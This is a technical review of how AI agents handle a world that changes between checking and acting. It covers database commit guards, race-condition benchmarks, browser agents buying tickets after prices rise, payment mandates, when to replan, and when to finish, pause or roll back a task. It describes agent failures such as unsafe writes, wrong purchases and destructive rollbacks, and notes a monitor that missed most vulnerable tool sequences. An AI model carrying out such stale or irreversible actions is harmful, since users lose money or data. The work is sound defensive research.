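To measure the difference, Zheng and colleagues built ShiftGuard, a test suite of sixteen operations such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting a role. It pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. In the main experiment, a script proposed the action that was correct for the data it had last read, and a second program changed the data between the check and the write. The experiment tested each method on 3,520 decisions in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with twenty trials of each operation under each of eleven conditions. The change invalidated the proposed action in 1,600 of these decisions and was harmless in another 1,600. Nothing changed in the remaining 320.

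| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

The 45.5% is 1,600 out of 3,520. Every invalidating change led to an unsafe write, and the separate check did no better than no check because the change always came just after it. The separate check did far better when changes arrived at random. In one busy setting, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe, while writes after a separate check were unsafe at most 0.2% of the time in any setting. The time between that check and the write was very short because both ran next to the database.

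The 80% also follows from the design, since 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes touched the record itself. In the random test with the most traffic, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and nearly half when 70% were. How often a version guard blocks needlessly therefore depends on how much irrelevant traffic the record gets.

In the forced test, the condition guard let through 1,920 safe writes, the version guard 640 and the any-change guard 320. PostgreSQL's strictest transaction mode did as well as the condition guard, but it had to retry whenever the record changed and took 0.68 milliseconds. These delays don't matter for an agent that reasons for several seconds.

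### Who should supply the version number

A version guard requires the version number the agent saw, and an easy way to get it is to have the model include it in its request. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 3,456 proposals from three small models, and unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe writes got through when the software instead used the version it had recorded while serving the read.

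The failure happens when the model misstates the version and the wrong number happens to match the record's new version. For example, the model reads version 17 but puts 18 in its proposal. Someone else's change then moves the record to version 18, so the numbers match and the guard allows the write. Phi-4-mini misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always copied the number correctly, and their rate of unsafe writes was at most 1.1%. A stronger model would probably make this mistake less often, but there is no reason to rely on the model for the version number when the software already has it.

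The message an agent receives after a block also affects whether it retries. In a separate test, the same kind of small model received one of four messages after an invalidating change, when no retry was safe. When the message mentioned only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried the unsafe write again in 48.2% of cases. Providing the authoritative state instead reduced this to 26.6%. The rate fell to 5.2% when the message added that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the precondition and its current value. The guard can block these retries too, but an agent that understands the block wastes less time on them.

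These experiments used sixteen operations, one local database and scripted races. Most of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A guard is ordinary code, so model size matters little to whether it works, but a leading model could have quite different rates of wrong version numbers and unsafe retries.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The condition guard's perfect score covers only the conditions someone wrote down. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on five hazards outside that list: an approval expires, a newer snapshot has already gone live, another program is already replacing the same credential, a file that looked unused gains a new user, or a shared quota runs out. The guard let the unsafe write through in all twenty trials of each.

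The version guard stopped the first three because those changes happened to touch the record that the agent had read. A version guard thus offers some protection against dangers that nobody thought of, but it also raises more false alarms. It is the better default for a rare and irreversible step on a record that seldom changes, such as deleting an archive. On a record that changes often and has well-understood rules, it would keep blocking good work.

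None of the three guards detected the new user of the file or the exhausted quota, because that information was in other tables. Adding the condition "no other record refers to this file" to the delete command prevented the deletion if the reference already existed. But if another program was adding a reference at that moment, the database checked the condition against an older snapshot of the data, and the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. These deletions stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock before checking, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

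A guard also fails if it reads an old copy of the facts. When Zheng and colleagues had the condition guard look up permissions in a cache that refreshed only occasionally, the guard missed every revocation in the forced test, as did a guard with no permission condition.

Permissions and spending limits are often stored in a different system from the record that the agent changes. Lyu and colleagues tested this with the refund, whose limit is in a separate policy record. After the agent had checked the refund against the policy, the limit fell below £80. A write that depended only on the order's version still went through in all 100 runs, while a write that also had to match the policy's version failed in all 100. The test repeated one sequence of events, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it happens.

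If the policy belongs to another company, no single database command can check both. That company's system then has to offer a reservation or a lease, which is a promise that the limit will hold for a set time, such as thirty seconds. Without one, Lyu and colleagues would block any irreversible action that depends on the limit.

Their own system, ATR, stores the reasons for a pending action and rechecks only those that a change affects. The refund depends on five facts: the order arrived, it was faulty, nobody has refunded it, £80 is within the limit, and the agent has the authority to issue it. If the limit drops from £100 to £90, ATR still allows the refund, but if it drops to £50, ATR blocks it. If the customer changes their name, ATR updates the name and carries on. If the product turns out not to be faulty, ATR requests a new plan. ATR gave the right answer in all 210,000 runs, but these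 were repetitions of only 15 cases, and the developers had written both the conditions and the right answers. In a more informative test, they randomly deleted links between critical facts and the decisions that relied on them. ATR had no other check to catch unsafe actions when a link was missing, so it allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of them with 1%, 5% and 10% of links deleted.

### How exposed today's agents are

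*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, listed just two papers on this race.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks allow a race condition, because a later call relies on something an earlier call read. A badly timed change could spoil the plans for these tasks, but the count does not measure actual harm.

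They tried three defences with an agent based on GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks only reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent produced. Fusing two calls into one tool worked best, since the model no longer had to reason between them. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. But a fused tool still reads before it writes, so it needs a commit guard to close the gap completely.

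With all three defences together, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is oddly low, given that a hand count found 55 of 66 plans vulnerable. It would make sense if only the monitor's detections were counted, since 14% of 55 is roughly 8 plans, or 12% of 66. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

The other paper is the browser study by Jiang and colleagues, whose check before each click appeared in the previous section. Before testing that check, they ran ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. Each case had a clear test of success. In one, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 while the agent decides and $700 by the time it clicks. All ten agents bought the ticket.

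Three of the ten agents resisted layout changes, such as a pop-up that covers the intended button. They identify a button by its place in the page's code, so the click still reaches the button if it moves and usually fails if it disappears. The other seven click at screen coordinates and hit whatever is there. But no agent resisted changed prices or expired codes, because a click on the intended button can still carry out the wrong purchase.

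Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a precondition and carry it out only if the precondition still holds. This commit guard for web pages would help with pop-ups, but the shop charges the price on its server, and that price may change before the page does. The server itself therefore has to check the price against the user's $600 limit.

### Price limits and expiry times

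Financial markets were checking conditions at the moment of a trade long before AI agents existed. A limit order to buy sets the highest price the buyer will pay, and the exchange fills it only at that price or better. A slippage limit makes the trade fail if the price has moved against the trader by more than a set percentage, such as 1%, since the quote. Both are condition guards, because the exchange tests the price as part of making the trade.

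Take the investor who has sold fund A for $10,000 and wants to buy fund B, and assume that B trades on an exchange. The agent sees a price of $50 and accepts up to 1% slippage, so it will pay at most $50.50. At that price $10,000 buys 198 whole shares. The agent could send an order to spend the $10,000 at whatever price it finds, or a limit order for 198 shares at $50.50:

| Price when the order arrives | Order without a limit | Limit order at $50.50 |
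|---|---|---|
| $49.00 | 204 shares for $9,996 | 198 shares for $9,702 |
| $50.30 | 198 shares for $9,959.40 | 198 shares for $9,959.40 |
| $55.00 | 181 shares for $9,955 | No purchase; $10,000 in cash |

If the price is $50.30, the agent's information is out of date, but the trade is still acceptable and goes through. A version guard would have blocked it. If the price is $55, the limit order fails, as the investor asked, but the swap is left half done. A tighter limit saves a little money but fails more often. For example, a limit of $50.10 would have blocked the trade at $50.30 to save about $40.

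A price limit does not test whether the reason for the trade still holds. Suppose the order stays open at the exchange, and three days later fund B reports heavy losses and drops to $45. The price is now below the limit, so the order fills just when the investor would no longer want it. An expiry time prevents this by cancelling any unfilled part of the order after, for example, one minute. It is crude, since it is based only on old decisions being more likely to be wrong, but it covers changes that nobody wrote a condition for.

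### How one agent payment protocol does it

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same two limits to shopping. PayPal, which supports AP2, gives the example of an agent that buys a pair of sneakers once a price condition is met. The user authorises a purchase by signing a "mandate". According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves the exact purchase. A user who won't be present signs an "open" mandate with limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a specific payment within those limits.

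One sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets an agent spend up to $200.00 at one named shop for one hour. Thirteen seconds after this permission is issued, the agent signs a payment of $199.00. The payment includes a hash, which is a code computed from the contents of the shop's signed offer. If the shop then raises the price to $205, it has to issue a new offer with a different hash, so the old payment no longer matches the offer. A new payment of $205 would exceed the cap, and the company that provides the payment credentials would have to reject it. If the new price were $199.50, the agent could sign a new payment without asking the user.

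Every closed mandate must include the exact amount, but the price range, permitted dates and expiry time are optional. For open mandates, AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. It also requires deterministic code, rather than a language model, to carry out the checks, which is sensible given how often some models miscopied a version number.

AP2 also lets a user set a total budget across repeated payments, and the same race can occur here. Suppose the budget is $1,000, the agent has spent $900, and two payments of $80 arrive together. The verifier checks each payment against the $900 total, finds that $980 is within the budget, and approves both, which brings the total to $1,060. The definition of the budget limit requires the verifier to add each approved amount to the total, but it does not require the check and the addition to happen in one step.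 A verifier can prevent the overspend with a single conditional write that adds $80 only if the total is at most $920.

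## How often an agent should reconsider its plan

A commit guard can stop a payment that is no longer correct, but by then the agent may have spent ten minutes preparing it. Reconsidering the plan along the way could have saved some of that time. Reconsidering also takes time, though, and an agent that does it after every step may get little else done.

### Why settled intentions help

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people form intentions partly because they can't keep thinking about everything. Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this argument into a design for artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). A real agent, unlike an ideal one, can't work out the best available action afresh at every moment, because deliberation takes time. The longer it deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in a way that undermines its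 reasoning.

A settled plan leaves an agent with less to decide. Once the trading agent intends to buy fund B, it only has to work out how. It can ignore options that would use up the cash, and it can plan the investor's other trades on the assumption that the portfolio will contain B. But this only works if the agent's plans are fairly stable.

In the design by Bratman and colleagues, a filter discards options that conflict with the current plan, and an override picks out the few that are worth considering anyway. Their example is Rosie, a robot sent to replace the picture tube of a faulty computer terminal. When Rosie arrives, it finds that the contrast is turned off. Adjusting the contrast is much cheaper than fitting a new tube, so reconsidering is worthwhile. If Rosie instead finds that the old tube is repairable, comparing repair with replacement may take so long that it would have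 done better to fit the new tube and move on, even if repair is the slightly better option.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in such a case and bold when it carries on. No override can be right every time, because the agent would have to know the result of its deliberation before deliberating. A more sensitive override misses fewer opportunities but wastes more time, a tradeoff similar to the one in setting a change detector's alarm threshold.

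### Three reasons to drop a goal

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque set out formally when an agent may drop a goal. The agent keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved it, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer applies. For example, the trading agent would stop trying to buy fund B once it had the shares, if B closed to new investors, or if the investor wanted B only for a tax benefit that had ended.

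A better offer is not on the list, so if fund C turns out to be slightly cheaper, the agent still buys B, unless it chose B for its low price. The rules also depend on what the agent believes. If B closed an hour ago and the agent hasn't checked since, it still has the goal of buying B. The rules therefore don't specify how often the agent should check and reconsider.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

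David Kinny and Michael Georgeff published the best-known test of this question in 1991. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before making another, while a cautious agent makes a new plan before every move. An agent's effectiveness is its score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved.

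Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Agents that seldom reconsidered their plans did better when the world changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered often did better when it changed fast, if planning was quick.

*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) reports a similar comparison with more detail on the settings. The grid was 20 squares wide, and each hole was worth 10 points and lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock. The world advanced between 1 and 80 ticks per agent step, and making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting.

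When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to about 28 ticks per step, and the cautious agent did better above that. At 28 ticks per step, a hole lasts only about 9 to 34 of the agent's steps, so it may well vanish while the agent is on its way. If it does, the bold agent keeps heading for where the hole was.

When planning took four steps, it hurt the cautious agent most. If a hole is nine moves away, the bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 9 = 13 steps. The cautious agent plans before each move and needs 9 × (4 + 1) = 45 steps, by which time the hole may be gone.

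In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a more complex Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match tiles to the shapes of holes. Pollack compared 14 degrees of persistence at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most persistent agent outscored the least persistent one at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest.

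The advantage of persistence first grew with the rate of change and then shrank. In a slow world, an agent has little to reconsider and plenty of time to do it. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by deliberating, but it also loses more by missing a good opportunity, and at high speeds the second loss catches up with the first. Caution was never the best strategy in these trials, probably because deliberation always took time and there was more to deliberate about.

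### Letting the agent choose when to deliberate

Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that adjusts its own boldness. They drew on work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action the agent can choose. The value of deliberating is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the loss caused by the delay.

For Tileworld, they reduced this to a simple rule. Let d be the distance to the hole the agent is heading for, D the average distance from the agent to all squares, and n the expected number of new holes since it last deliberated. The agent carries on if d < D/n, and otherwise reconsiders. If D is 10 and the hole is 6 squares away, the agent carries on when it expects one new hole, because D/n is 10, but reconsiders when it expects two, because D/n is then 5.

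This adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change when planning took no time. It was about as effective as the bold agent when planning took four steps, but made far fewer moves.

Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent the rate at which holes appear, which a real agent would have to estimate. Their Tileworld rule also leaves out the penalty for planning, although the general formula includes it. As a result, the agent reconsidered *more* often when planning was slow, because more holes appeared while it planned.

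### When interrupting a plan cannot hurt

Under certain assumptions, an agent can safely drop a course of action as soon as a better one is available. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved this in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* for agents that choose among "options", courses of action that last many steps, such as opening a door.

Let Q(s, o) be the expected total reward if the agent, now in state s, continues option o to its end and then chooses new options by its usual rule. Let V(s) be the expected total reward if it drops o and chooses a new option by that rule now. The theorem concerns an agent that interrupts o whenever

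Q(s, o) < V(s).

From every starting state, this agent's expected reward is at least as high as if it always finished its options. It is higher from any starting state where the agent might interrupt one.

To see why, start with an agent that may interrupt only its first option. Until it interrupts, it does exactly what an agent without this permission would do. When it interrupts, choosing afresh is worth V(s), which is more than Q(s, o), the value of finishing the option. If it never interrupts, the two agents do equally well, so the permission can't lower the expected reward. The same argument applies to each later option.

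Sutton and colleagues illustrated the benefit of interruption with a simulated robot that crosses a space by heading straight for one landmark after another. The robot took 600 steps when it had to reach each landmark before choosing the next. With interruption, it could turn early and took 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route. This required little extra computation because the planner had already calculated the values that the robot needed to compare.

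### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem assumes that the agent knows both values exactly. Suppose continuing is really worth 100 and the best alternative 95, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The alternative will look better in about 36% of comparisons. If the agent makes ten comparisons with independent errors, there is a 99% chance that the alternative will look better at least once, so reconsidering more often makes a mistaken switch more likely. Requiring the alternative to look better by at least 30 reduces that chance to about 6%, but the agent then also misses some worthwhile switches.

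Poor estimates may also explain why the bold agent did better than the cautious one in slow worlds even when planning took no time. Schut and Wooldridge's agents always chose the nearest hole, which is not always the best one to visit next. A cautious agent that switches to every nearer hole may repeatedly leave a good route for a worse one.

Switching also has to carry no penalty, or the values have to include it. If switching carries a penalty c that the values leave out, such as a cancellation fee, the agent should switch only when V(s) − Q(s, o) is greater than c. The penalty for thinking is different because it applies even when the agent decides to carry on.

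Finally, the description of the state has to include half-done work. Suppose the folder agent has copied all the files and deleted half the originals when it reconsiders. If it has recorded only "move the folder to the new disk", it might reasonably start again by clearing the new disk, which would destroy the only copies of the files whose originals it had deleted.

The values also apply only to the world the agent calculated them for. They can account for a cup that sometimes slides, but if priority 1 changes from meaning highest to meaning lowest, both Q and V may be wrong.

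### What reconsidering costs a language-model agent

A language-model agent usually has no stored values to compare, so it has to reason about the plan again, which takes seconds and costs money. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that replanning can also get slower during a task, as the record of observations and failures grows. Its controller, BRACE, therefore decides whether to replan at all and limits the tokens and time for each attempt.

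A rough calculation shows how the costs set the interval. Suppose each review of the plan costs c, invalidating changes arrive at an average rate of λ per second, and every second of work on an invalid plan costs w. If the agent reviews its plan every T seconds, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, so the total cost per second is about

c/T + λwT/2,

as long as T is much shorter than the usual time between changes. The cost is lowest when T = √(2c/(λw)). If a review costs 2 cents, wasted work costs 1 cent a second and a change comes every ten minutes, the agent should review its plan about every 49 seconds. If changes come four times as often, the interval halves. This only covers losses that build up gradually. An irreversible step needs a check of its own, however recently the agent reviewed the plan.

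Experiments with language models also favour planning at moderate intervals. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B on a graph-search task and in Crafter, a simple survival game similar to Minecraft. The model planned at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never, and an intermediate frequency worked best in both environments. Both environments wait while the model thinks, so delay cannot explain why constant planning did worse. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent new plans of uneven quality make the agent backtrack and switch between subgoals. Delay would add to the harm in an environment that keeps changing while the agent plans.

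A well-chosen trigger can eliminate most plan reviews. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that works with a partner and replans only when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. In one setting it replanned 2.0 times per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. The agent replanned 43 times with a periodic trigger, 119 times with a separate language model acting as judge, and 169 times with a rule based on completed steps and held items. These three triggers earned rewards between 1,480 and 1,510. In some other settings one of the three earned more than the partner-based trigger, but none did so consistently.

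A perfect trigger for replanning won't help if the world changes faster than the agent can plan. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) tested route planning on three maps. Planning took only milliseconds, but in 0.6%, 10.8% and 11.1% of cases, it took longer than the resulting plan stayed valid. An agent that simply replans could then remain at the start forever. Language models are much slower. If a model needs 9 seconds to plan and invalidating changes arrive at random every 3 seconds on average, only about 5% of plans are still valid when they are ready. The agent would need about 20 attempts on average, or three minutes, to get a valid plan.

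An agent can keep acting while it thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduces AgileThinker, which combines quick responses with extended reasoning that runs at the same time. In tests on three real-time games, AgileThinker did better than either method alone as the tasks became harder and time pressure grew.

The length of the plan matters too. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that plan all the way to the goal by guessing hidden facts with agents that plan only as far as they can see. Both solved similar shares of the tasks. In a navigation game with accurate hints about the layout, the agents with long plans made about 40% fewer model calls but had more failed attempts. Huang and colleagues recommend long plans where mistakes are easy to undo, such as when browsing a familiar website,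 and short plans where mistakes are hard to undo, such as when running a laboratory procedure. The hidden facts in their tests never changed, and a changing world would probably strengthen the case for short plans.

### When other people rely on the plan

Bratman's argument weakens as planning takes less time and computation. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) derives that if making a new plan took none, the only reason to keep a worse plan would be that other people or agents depend on it. Suppose a cancelled flight spoils a group's itinerary. A new itinerary is worth $30 more than a repaired one, but it changes eight bookings instead of two. If each changed booking causes the group $4 of trouble, the six extra changes cost $24, so the new itinerary is better. At $6 each, they cost $36, so the agent should repair the old one.

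The same costs can justify continuing with a plan the agent would never choose if it were starting from scratch. In Tewari's model, each repair also makes later repairs harder, until a new plan becomes worthwhile.

However, the model assumes that the agent knows what each plan is worth. An agent that misjudges plans has another reason to keep its current one, even if thinking takes no time or resources and nobody else is involved. The experiments by Paglieri and colleagues are consistent with this, since constant planning did harm even though the worlds did not change while the agent was thinking and nobody relied on its plans.

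## Choosing whether to finish, pause, abort or roll back

An agent is halfway through changing the prices in an online shop when it gets a message saying that the manager may have approved a newer price list. The agent may be loading the wrong prices, or the newer list may be for next month's sale. If the agent waits to find out, the shop will show a mix of old and new prices in the meantime.

### Comparing the expected losses

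Let p be the probability that the change is invalidating, which here means that the agent's list is out of date. Suppose the shop faces these losses:

- If the agent finishes with the wrong list, the shop loses $1,000 on orders at the wrong prices.
- If the list was right but the agent doesn't finish, the sale starts late and the shop loses $100.
- If the catalogue stays half changed, the mismatched prices cost the shop $300.
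- Undoing the changes made so far costs $50 and works 90% of the time. When it fails, the catalogue stays half changed.

Finishing does harm only if the list is wrong, so its expected loss is 1,000p. Undoing always costs $50, has a one in ten chance of leaving the $300 mess, and forfeits $100 if the list was right after all. Its expected loss is

50 + 0.1 × 300 + 100(1 − p) = 180 − 100p.

Finishing is better while 1,000p < 180 − 100p, which means until p reaches 180/1,100, or about 0.16.

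The agent could also abort and leave the catalogue as it is. The expected loss is then 300 + 100(1 − p) = 400 − 100p, which is always $220 more than if it undoes the changes. Aborting this way only makes sense if undoing is impossible, and even then finishing is better if p is below 400/1,100, or about 0.36.

Both thresholds come from one formula. Let W be the loss from a wrong finish, L the loss from dropping a valid task, and E the expected loss from getting out of the half-done state. The agent should finish if

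p < (E + L)/(W + L).

E is 80 if the agent can try to undo its work and 300 if it can't. Before the agent has changed any prices, E is 0 and the threshold is only 0.09. The agent therefore needs stronger evidence to stop midway than to decline the task at the start. The formula leaves out the time already spent because no choice can recover it.

### What a pause is worth

Suppose the agent can instead pause and ask the manager, which costs $10 and always gets the right answer. If the list is valid, the agent finishes and loses nothing more. If the list is out of date, the agent undoes its work, with an expected loss of $80. The expected loss from pausing is 10 + 80p dollars. Pausing beats finishing when p is above 10/920, or about 0.01, and beats undoing when p is below 170/180, or about 0.94.

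| p | Finish | Undo | Pause and ask | Abort without undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | **$5** | $179.50 | $10.40 | $399.50 |
| 0.05 | $50 | $175 | **$14** | $395 |
| 0.30 | $300 | $150 | **$34** | $370 |
| 0.60 | $600 | $120 | **$58** | $340 |
| 0.97 | $970 | **$83** | $87.60 | $303 |

The manager's answer is worth most when finishing and undoing look equally good, which happens when p is about 0.16. Either choice then has an expected loss of about $164. Knowing the truth first would cut this to $13, so finding out is worth up to about $150. If the manager is on a long flight and the half-changed catalogue would stay online for hours, pausing might cost that whole $150, and it would then be the best choice only when p is between 0.163 and 0.167.

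Pausing to ask is worth less if the answer is unreliable. If the manager is wrong one time in ten, the $10 pause is best from about 0.03 to 0.60. People also give worse answers if an agent asks too often, and if they always approve, the agent learns nothing by asking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, warns that requests to confirm trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything.

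The agent can often find out for itself. If the shop keeps a record of which price list is current, the agent can check it in a second instead of asking the manager.

### What the comparison leaves out

The biggest omission is the option to adapt. If the newer list differs in only twenty prices, the agent can correct those and carry on, which may be better than any of the four choices in the table. This option makes pausing even more useful, because the agent can use the pause to find out what changed as well as whether the change matters.

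The comparison also assumes p is known. A developer could estimate it from logs by counting how often similar messages turned out to matter, but an agent that guesses may be far off. If p is 0.25 and the agent believes it is 0.10, the agent finishes, with an expected loss of $250. Undoing would have reduced the expected loss to $155.

A fixed threshold implies a judgment about losses, even if nobody made it deliberately. NightWatch, the screen watcher that Su and colleagues built, cancels a click when it estimates a probability of at least 0.8 that the target has gone or changed. No half-done state is involved, so E is 0 and the formula gives a threshold of L/(W + L). This equals 0.8 only if cancelling a good click is four times as bad as making a wrong one. That ratio may suit a game in which every lost second matters, but it would be reckless for a payment.

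The losses are also rough guesses, and some affect the decision much more than others. If a wrong finish cost $10,000, the threshold between finishing and undoing would fall from 0.16 to about 0.02. An action with a low average loss can still carry a small chance of ruin. A shop that could not survive the worst outcome should cap the risk of that outcome instead of minimising the average loss.

Finally, the world can change again during the pause. The manager's answer might be out of date by the time the agent resumes, so the agent still needs a commit guard on the remaining writes.

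### Points of no return

If getting out of the half-done state (E) is at least as bad as a wrong finish (W), the formula gives a threshold of 1 or more. The agent is then past the point of no return and should finish even if it is certain that the change is invalidating.

Some professions work out beforehand when it will be too late to abort. Before take-off, an airline crew calculates a decision speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can start to abort the take-off and still stop within the available distance. It must also be high enough for the aircraft to complete the take-off safely if an engine has just failed.

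A simplified calculation shows where the upper limit comes from. Take an aircraft that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3. Reaching speed v uses v²/4 metres of runway, and stopping from that speed uses another v²/6. On a runway of 2,500 metres, the two together fit only if v is at most 77 metres per second, or about 150 knots. On a runway of 2,000 metres, the limit is about 135 knots. (A real calculation also allows for the pilot's reaction time.)

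If no speed meets both requirements, the aircraft is too heavy for that runway and the crew must not attempt the take-off. This rule ensures that if an engine fails at any point on the runway, the aircraft can either stop or fly.

Crews also become less willing to stop as the aircraft speeds up. Below about 80 or 100 knots, depending on the airline, they stop for most warnings. Above that, they stop only for serious problems such as an engine failure or a fire. After V1, they continue the takeoff unless the aircraft can't fly. If an engine catches fire then, they take off and come back to land.

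Fixing the decision point in advance means nobody has to weigh the options in the second or two available. A software agent can do the same. For the agent that swaps fund A for fund B, that point is the sale of A, because aborting before then loses almost nothing. Just before the sale, the agent should check that B is still open to buyers, that its price is acceptable and that the investor's approval still stands.

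A point of no return fixed in advance can go out of date. If the runway is wetter than the crew assumed, the aircraft needs more room to stop and the calculated V1 is too high. An agent likewise has to recalculate its point of no return when the facts behind it change.

### Keeping a way back

An agent can also lower E before anything goes wrong by choosing steps it can undo. Zhai and colleagues say an agent's ability to adapt depends on the kinds of step in its task. They measure it with a reversibility ratio, the share of the task's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If an event-planning agent has nine tools that search or edit drafts and three that send, book or pay, the ratio is 0.75.

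They conclude from this that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n steps with unavoidable costs. That doesn't follow, because the ratio counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. The event planner might take twenty steps without sending, booking or paying for anything, or it might make ten bookings. And a booking needs compensation only if it conflicts with the new request.

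Zhai and colleagues' method for handling a changed request looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request. The agent undoes what it can from that step onwards, then makes a new plan. The researchers prove that this is the most efficient place to roll back to if three assumptions hold: only compensable and irreversible steps can make earlier work unusable, undoing more steps never takes less effort, and discarding more steps never wastes less work.

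The first assumption is reasonable when a user changes the request, which is the case the paper studies, but it fails when the world changes. Reading a price changes nothing, so the method never checks whether that step is still valid, and the agent may base its new plan on the old price. The second assumption can fail too, since cancelling a whole package holiday sometimes costs less than changing one flight.

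The proof also considers only rollbacks that discard everything after a certain point. Suppose the agent sends a proposal with the wrong menu and then books the right venue. The method cancels the venue booking along with the proposal, although the agent only needed to send a corrected proposal.

The experiments could hardly reveal this weakness. Zhai and colleagues used three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, and the new request arrived immediately after the first compensable step and contradicted it. There was normally only one step to undo. A language model then scored the results from 1 to 5:

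| Response to the new request | Quality with DeepSeek-V3 | Quality with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Steps discarded with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know it from the start (for comparison) | 3.79 | 3.74 | 0 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 2.48 | 11.4 |
| Undo from the first conflict | 3.07 | 2.07 | 0.8 |
| Add it to the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 1.88 | 0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 2.08 | 0 |

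Undoing the work from the first conflict onward did about as well as starting again with DeepSeek-V3 and saved a lot of work, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it did no better than ignoring the user. Rolling back helps only if the model can make a sensible new plan.

The link between adaptability and the reversibility ratio (the share of tools that are reversible or harmless) is weaker than the theory suggests. When every tool was reversible or harmless, the method with DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19 points lower than an agent that knew the new request from the start. At ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the gap was 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 points. The gap was larger when some steps had no exact inverse, but it did not keep growing as the share of such steps rose.

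Their practical advice is still sound. Agents should have tools with an undo function and should leave irreversible steps until late. The pricing agent could enter all the new prices in a draft and publish them together. It would then never leave the catalogue half changed, and it could stop at any point before publishing without affecting the catalogue.

### What developers tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop halfway through. Claude should ideally raise its concerns before starting a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

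The comparison of expected losses supports this. If p is 0.2 and the pricing agent hasn't started, declining is better because its expected loss is $80, compared with $200 for going ahead. If p is still 0.2 but the agent is halfway through and can neither undo its work nor ask, finishing is better because its expected loss is still $200, compared with $380 for stopping.

Anthropic doesn't treat inaction as automatically safe. Askell and Carlsmith write that failing to help usually has downsides, even if they are sometimes worth accepting. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but think rules make sense where errors are severe or individual judgment may not be reliable enough. V1 is a good example of such a rule.

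The surgeon's example does not justify resisting a person who tells the agent to stop. The constitution gives high priority to not undermining people with the authority to halt an action. Claude can point out that the catalogue is half changed, but the manager decides whether to let Claude finish.

OpenAI's guidance deals more with preparing for an interruption. In the 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models to prefer actions they can easily reverse without help. Before an irreversible step, a model should consider backing up the current state, doing a trial run, and recording what it has done and how to reverse it. In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model suggests archiving them instead.

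The same version requires the user and the model to agree on a scope of autonomy. The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must pause for approval. It must also include a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. That limit could expire while the catalogue is half changed, so an agent should not start a step it can't finish or undo in the time left.

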